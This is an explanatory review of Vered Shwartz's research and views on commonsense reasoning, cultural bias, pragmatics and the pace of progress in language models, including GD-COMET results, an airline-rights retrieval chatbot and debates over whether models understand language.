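Shared background knowledge varies from place to place, so something people leave unsaid in one place may be unknown in another. Shwartz argues that models fill the gaps with North American assumptions because most English text on the web comes from the United States. In her main example, a couple enjoy a dinner in Madrid and leave a 100-euro note for a 96-euro bill. In 2023 ChatGPT suggested that they were frugal, on a tight budget or unhappy with the service.

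Shwartz told UBC Science that a tip of four per cent in Spain "likely meant exceptional service". That is also a guess, since the couple may have rounded up or not wanted to wait for change. ChatGPT's explanation was still worse, because the story names the city and says that the dinner was delightful. According to her slides, when ChatGPT went by the Spanish norm, it concluded that the couple were kind and had appreciated the service. It could evidently reason from the right custom but didn't use it by default.

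Shwartz reported in an essay for The Conversation that by early 2024 ChatGPT correctly mentioned cultural differences when asked whether a tip was appropriate. She could not tell whether OpenAI had trained a newer version on more data or had patched this behaviour. She noted that the web is full of tipping guides in English. She found that ChatGPT made a similar assumption about a story in which guests arrive for dinner at 8:30 p.m. It offered reasons why they were late, although the story never said when they were due.

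With her student Mehar Bhatia, Shwartz tested whether cultural facts in the training data would help. *GD-COMET* (Bhatia and Shwartz, 2023) builds on COMET, a model trained on the everyday inferences of North American crowdworkers. Told that someone eats a "dutch baby", a kind of pancake, COMET inferred that the person was disgusting and would want "to wash the baby". Bhatia and Shwartz trained COMET's underlying language model first on 770,000 statements about food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions around the world, and then on COMET's original data. The new model inferred that the person eating the dutch baby would feel full and satisfied.

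The Dutch baby pancake is a weak test of understanding because the collection that supplied the statements includes one explaining what a Dutch baby is. The other tests are more informative. Ten graduate students, two from each of five countries, rated both programs' inferences about their own culture on a scale from 0 to 3. The average rating for cultural relevance rose from 2.32 to 2.62 for India and from 1.93 to 2.13 for South Korea.

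They also added each program's inferences to a model that answers questions about scenes from films and television. In one scene, set in Somalia, a woman gets a henna tattoo. The new version correctly answered that she was about to get married, whereas the old one had answered that she wanted to buy henna.

| Model | All regions | Western scenes | African scenes | East Asian scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
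| No added inferences | 58.6% | 65.3% | 58.2% | 47.9% |
| Cultural facts without COMET's data | 52.7% | 57.7% | 51.9% | 41.9% |
| COMET | 59.6% | 66.8% | 57.7% | 49.6% |
| GD-COMET | 63.5% | 69.9% | 64.8% | 53.1% |
| People | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% | 83.1% |

GD-COMET was four points better than COMET overall but still 25 points behind people. It gained about as much on Western scenes as on East Asian ones, so knowledge of non-Western cultures probably does not explain the whole improvement. Cultural facts helped only after the program had also learned to draw everyday conclusions, and the model that had only the facts did worse than the one with no added inferences.

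### Knowledge, context and the use of both

Shwartz tends to present these examples together as evidence that models lack common sense or context, but they involve three different failures. A program may lack a fact, such as what a Dutch baby is. It may lack access to the situation, such as who wrote a tweet. Or it may have everything it needs and fail to use it. More training data helps with missing facts, while missing access calls for a camera, a record of earlier conversations or a question to the user. Only the third failure is clearly a failure of reasoning.

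| Example | What the reader needs | Does the text supply the situation? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery headline | Facts about anaesthetics and concerts | Yes | COMET muddled the order of events |
| Sexist-sounding tweet | The author's identity | No | A careful reader stays unsure |
| Tip in Madrid | Spanish customs | Yes | ChatGPT applied American customs in 2023 |
| "Dutch baby" | The meaning of the name | Yes | COMET did not know the dish |
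| Mud pie | What adults and children mean by it | Yes | ChatGPT got it right |

The mud pie from Shwartz's January 2024 interview is a useful counterexample. ChatGPT used the words "adult" and "child" as context to work out whether "mud pie" meant the dessert or actual mud.

A researcher can often find out which failure has occurred by asking for the missing fact separately. If the model states the Spanish custom correctly and still misreads the couple in Madrid, it had the fact and did not use it. Shwartz and colleagues built a method around this possibility in 2020 and called it self-talk. Take the sentence "Children need to eat more vegetables because they are healthy", where the program must decide whether "they" means the children or the vegetables. The program first has a language model ask itself a question, such as what the purpose of vegetables is. The model answers that they provide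 nutrients and energy. The program adds this answer to each reading of the sentence and computes a score from the probability of all n words:

score = −(1/n) × log P(w₁, …, wₙ)

A lower score means more plausible text, so the program chooses the reading with the lowest score. Shwartz and Choi note that knowledge generated this way is noisy but can improve performance on commonsense tasks. If a model does better after using text it generated itself, it already had some of the relevant knowledge.

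### The oven recipe

Shwartz's favourite example is harder to classify. She used Google Translate to turn a Hebrew cake recipe into English for her Canadian partner, and it left the preheating temperature at 180 degrees. Israeli readers would take this as Celsius, but her partner's recipes use Fahrenheit. At 180°F (82°C), the cake would come out underbaked. The correct setting was 356°F.

Shwartz presents this as a case of missing context in her interview with UBC Language Sciences and in her November 2025 essay. But the program did not need to know who would read the translation or where, because "180°C" would have been clear to any reader. The evidence for Celsius was in the recipe itself, which was in Hebrew and was for a cake, and 180°F (82°C) is too cool for baking a cake. Other details could weaken this inference, such as the recipe being for dried tomatoes instead, but a careful human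 translator would have made it.

The missing unit is therefore mostly a failure to use information in the text. The failure is mild, because the program's job was to translate the words, and Shwartz says that it "worked just as expected". Converting the figure to Fahrenheit, by contrast, would have required information about the reader. Google Translate is also a specialised tool, so the example is weak evidence of what a chatbot would do if asked to adapt the recipe for a Canadian kitchen.

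### Which examples still hold

The experiments in this section all used models from 2023 or earlier, so their scores do not establish what the models of late 2026 can do. GPT-5's strong results on false-belief stories show that a newer model can draw at least some unstated conclusions, but those stories do not test sarcasm, memes or local customs. Deveci and Ataman found a lack of new commonsense benchmarks, so company announcements are little help either.

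Shwartz has followed the tipping example for longest as the models changed. By early 2024, the version set in Madrid had largely stopped working as a criticism. Her November 2025 essay uses a version with a five per cent tip and no country. She writes that models suggest bad service, a tight budget or a miscalculation, and miss the possibility that the person lives where small tips are normal. It is fair to call that answer narrow, but the criticism is weaker than before because the question no longer includes the location, which was the clue the model overlooked. Asking why someone tipped five per cent also already suggests that the tip was unusual. Shwartz does not name the models or say how often they answered this way.

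Her point about access to the situation has held up best, because it does not depend on how well a model reasons. In June 2025 she told UBC Language Sciences that pragmatics, the use of situation and shared background to convey more than the literal words, was "still more present in human interactions". Chatbots can now accept photographs and refer back to earlier conversations, so they have more of the context than they did in 2023. But they still have only the context that someone gives them, and a user who follows Grice's maxim will leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention.

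## Her forecast of slow progress and her place in the debate

Shwartz ended her November 2025 essay on language technologies with a forecast. They are here to stay and will get better, she wrote, but not dramatically, "at least not soon". Her argument has four steps:

1. Massive amounts of data were the main cause of recent progress.
2. The data is running out, as even OpenAI admits.
3. LLMs still invent facts and reason in a limited way, and they are overconfident and socially biased, although many people are working on these faults.
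4. Dramatic breakthroughs are therefore unlikely soon, and real progress will require "additional ideas to supplement our current data-driven approaches".

She does not say what would count as a dramatic breakthrough or how long "soon" is. Her heading refers to language technologies in general, but the sentence about breakthroughs immediately follows the list of faults. She may have meant that models would not become much more capable, or only that nobody would soon fix those faults. Her argument supports the forecast about the faults better than the one about overall capability.

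### Whether data was the main cause

Her best evidence for the first step comes from translation. Programs translate well between English and French, which have a lot of text online, and badly into and out of Igbo, a Nigerian language that has little. In her book, Shwartz recalls entering the letter "i" 76 times, separated by spaces, into Google Translate in 2018, with Igbo as the source language. It returned an English sentence about the law of Moses. Religious texts exist in many languages, so they probably make up much of the Igbo training data, and nobody had trained the program to reject input that was not a sentence.

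This shows that a shortage of data holds a program back, but not that data was the main cause of progress in languages that had plenty. By her own account, Google Translate made 60 per cent fewer errors on several popular language pairs after Google switched from statistical methods to neural networks in 2016. Both kinds of program learned from existing translations, so much of that improvement came from a better method.

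### Is reinforcement learning the new idea?

The shortage in her second step is of text written by people. Developers can partly avoid it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. Developers need problems and a way to check the answers, but nobody has to write out the solutions.

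Ten months before Shwartz's essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning had raised one model's score on an American mathematics competition from about 16% to 71%. The model had first learned from a huge collection of text, so the new training supplemented the data-driven approach, which is what Shwartz said new ideas would have to do.

It is debatable whether this is what she had in mind. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and she also wrote that researchers would have to "go back to the drawing board", which suggests something more radical than another stage of training. But her forecast is in trouble on either reading. If reinforcement learning counts as a new idea, she was right that progress needed one and wrong to expect a long wait, because developers were already using it. If it doesn't count, models were already making large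 gains without the new ideas she thought necessary. (Companies publish too little about their training to show how much of their models' progress came from this source.)

Her call for new ideas, at least, was conventional. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers whether larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, though respondents guessed on average that 47% would.

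Reinforcement learning works best where a program can recognise a right answer, as in mathematics and coding. No program can check an explanation of why a couple in Madrid left four euros on the table, or of what somebody meant by a meme. Fast progress in mathematics therefore need not bring equally fast progress in everyday inference, which also supports her case.

### The faults that remain

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of other people's experiments, also supports her third step. Song, Han and Goodman conclude that serious failures persist even in seemingly simple situations, and trace some of them to next-word training, which rewards completing a pattern over deliberate reasoning. They say newer models solve many standard theory-of-mind tests but can fail when the stories change. The newer models they name there are GPT-4o and o1-mini,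 both from 2024, so this part of the survey cannot show what the models of late 2026 get wrong.

The survey deals with reasoning, so it leaves open what has happened to hallucination.

### Reviews of the book and her remarks in 2026

Some of her everyday examples were out of date by the time reviewers read them. Shwartz reports that in 2023 ChatGPT misread the headline about Stevie Wonder's kidney surgery. The linguist Carrie Ankerstein (2026), in *Reviews*, recounts entering it again in January 2026. This time ChatGPT explained that only the announcement coincided with the concert. It also described how tipping differs between North America, Europe and Asia, a topic on which Shwartz had found a North American bias. These are single trials of famous examples, and OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT on either of them. Shwartz herself warns in her last chapter that some of her claims about what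 AI can't do "may be outdated by the time you read this".

Ankerstein liked the book very much and wrote that it made her laugh out loud. Her one real criticism was that Shwartz, as a computer scientist, could have said more about how the programs work. She was also unconvinced by Shwartz's worry that people will change how they speak to suit machines and then speak that way to each other, since people have always adapted their style to the situation. Ross Smith, reviewing the book for The Linguist (2026), a magazine for language professionals, called it "thoughtful and engaging" but found the title slightly misleading because the book covers much more than translation. Neither reviewer assesses Shwartz's views on the pace of progress.

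A search for later remarks found no public revision of the forecast. In September 2026, her university listed her as an expert available to journalists in UBC News' *UBC experts on AI safety and regulation* (2026), which included no comment from her.

### Assisting people in medicine and law

In June 2025 Shwartz told UBC Language Sciences that, because of these faults, she feared a rush to use LLMs in sensitive fields and a temptation to cut costs by replacing people. She would rather take the time to use them "to augment people where appropriate".

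In her May 2024 slides, Shwartz asks whether you would take an ear problem to a doctor who has read all the medical literature or to an ear specialist. She also asks whether, for a divorce, you would choose someone who knows the laws of every country or a family lawyer in your province. The questions illustrate the value of specialised and local knowledge, but they do not show that an LLM lacks it, and the comparison would no longer be persuasive if a model did better than specialists on their own cases. Her stronger grounds for keeping people involved are the harm an error could do and whether anyone could notice it.

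Her example of a more cautious design is a chatbot for airline passengers in Canada, which she and her co-authors describe in *Empowering Air Travelers* (Taranukhin, Ravi and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers who advise passengers on their rights were receiving more questions than they could handle. A wrong answer can cost a passenger money, as had recently happened with Air Canada's chatbot.

The usual design for such a system is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and an LLM writes an answer from them. Taranukhin and colleagues kept the search and dropped the written answer. Their chatbot works in four stages:

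1. GPT-4 rewrites the passenger's message so that it makes sense without the earlier conversation.
2. GPT-4 splits it into simple questions, for example one about a cancelled flight and another about damaged luggage.
3. The program turns each question and each passage from 88 web pages of rules and guidance into a list of numbers, and compares the lists.
4. It shows up to five passages for each question, with links to the originals, and drops any question for which it finds nothing relevant.

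The comparison in the third stage uses cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage d it is

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

This score is highest when the two lists point in the same direction, which usually means the texts are about the same thing. The program ignores passages that score 0.7 or less.

For comparison with their own chatbot, Taranukhin and colleagues gave a system of the usual design 40 passenger problems together with the correct documents. Eleven of its answers (27.5%) contained a hallucination. Four were factually wrong and nine included information that was not in the documents, with two having both faults. Their own chatbot cannot hallucinate because it only displays passages that people wrote.

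A chatbot that doesn't hallucinate can still give a wrong answer. On her slides, Shwartz summarised the aim as high precision, with low recall tolerated. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that are retrieved. Precision was 0.78 and recall 0.83, so roughly a fifth of what passengers saw was irrelevant. The chatbot's main advantage is that its mistakes are easier to see. A passenger with a cancelled flight can easily tell that a passage about luggage is irrelevant, but not that a rule in a fluent answer is invented.

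Fifteen people with no background in language technology tried the prototype chatbot and a Google search. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated their satisfaction at 2.46 for the chatbot and 1.51 for Google, though they found Google slightly easier to use. These ratings don't show whether the chatbot helped anyone understand their rights correctly. The chatbot also leaves passengers to apply general rules to their own cases, which is the hardest part of the reasoning.

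### Existential threats and present harm

Shwartz thinks that developers play down the faults of their products because they want to sell them. In the June 2025 interview, she cited the tiny print that warns ChatGPT and Gemini users about mistakes. She also cited the talk of "existential threats" at some companies, which she said were trying to convince people that their technology is powerful enough to threaten humanity. In her view, this distracts from the harm that faulty products already do. In her November essay, she gives the example of a model that reflects a North American outlook, which may discriminate against people from other cultures when hospitals or recruiters use it.

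A company's description of its product as dangerously powerful can be true even if the company benefits from it, and people with nothing to sell are worried too. Michael and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and 73% of the respondents worked in universities. Thirty-six percent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and some of those who disagreed said they would have accepted a milder wording. Most respondents were also critical of the companies, with 74% saying that private firms had too much influence on the field.

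The survey shows that the worry did not originate in the marketing of chatbots, but it does not show that the danger is real. "Plausible" is a weak claim, the question was about AI in general, and the respondents were volunteers who made up about 5% of eligible researchers. Shwartz spoke only of "some companies", and her complaint is fair against any company that uses a future danger to draw attention away from present faults. It does not address the concerns of independent researchers, and she did not claim that it did.

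### Other views on whether models understand

Michal Kosinski and Sébastien Bubeck's group at Microsoft are among the researchers who make the strongest claims for what models can do. Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could solve false-belief stories. That year, Bubeck and his colleagues wrote that they saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 and that it had a very advanced level of theory of mind. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shwartz and her co-authors replied that both had generalised too far from too few examples, 40 in Kosinski's case and 10 in that of Bubeck's group.

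One of those co-authors, Maarten Sap, went further in an interview for *Can a Machine Know That We Know What It Knows?* (Whang, 2023). He said that even a score of 95% would not be evidence of real theory of mind, because models usually fail in a patterned way. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik told Whang that she had read enough about general relativity to know the words, but would be stumped if asked for a new prediction. She thought a model's theory of mind was similar. Her comparison suggests that seeing whether a model can handle something new is a better test than looking for a higher score.

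Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more sweeping argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between the form of language, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A program trained only on form never observes what speakers intend, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning. They imagine a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to build a weapon from sticks, the octopus does not know what the words refer to.

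The usual reply is that people write about the world, so the patterns in their text contain a good deal of information about it. Shwartz's own experiments partly support this reply, because the models she tested in 2020 had learned trivial facts that texts seldom state. Like Bender and Koller, she emphasizes the speaker's intention and the situation, but she treats what is missing as something researchers can measure and partly supply.

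Some researchers between the two camps doubt that "understanding" refers to a single thing. In 2023, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and David Krakauer suggested that there may be different modes of understanding with different strengths. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in the Quanta Magazine podcast *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* that she had not "picked a side". She expects scientists to break words like "understand" into many smaller, more precise concepts, and she thinks that by "really understand" people may partly mean being human. She also told Quanta Magazine that dismissing a model as "just math" would apply to the mind too, because the scientists who study it generally hope to find a model of it.

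In practice, Shwartz, like Pavlick, breaks understanding down into abilities and tests them separately. But she is more willing than Pavlick to give a verdict, and her verdicts are usually negative.

Researchers in her field were evenly split before ChatGPT. In the 2022 survey, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". That figure refers to the 327 respondents who had recently published at least two papers in the field, leaving out those who declined to take a side. Press reports, including Whang's, wrongly gave it as a share of all 480 people who completed the survey. The question was about what a future model could do, so a researcher could agree and still think that every model of 2022 understood nothing. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images and other data, which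 suggests that some respondents shared Bender and Koller's worry about training on text alone. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding.

Shwartz's experiments do not address the question that divided them. In a footnote to the theory-of-mind paper, she and her co-authors leave it "up to philosophers" whether an LLM, or anything non-biological, could develop human-like cognition and theory of mind. Bender and Koller's conclusion would apply to a text-trained model however well it performed, but Shwartz and her colleagues would have reason to change their minds if a model handled every altered story correctly.
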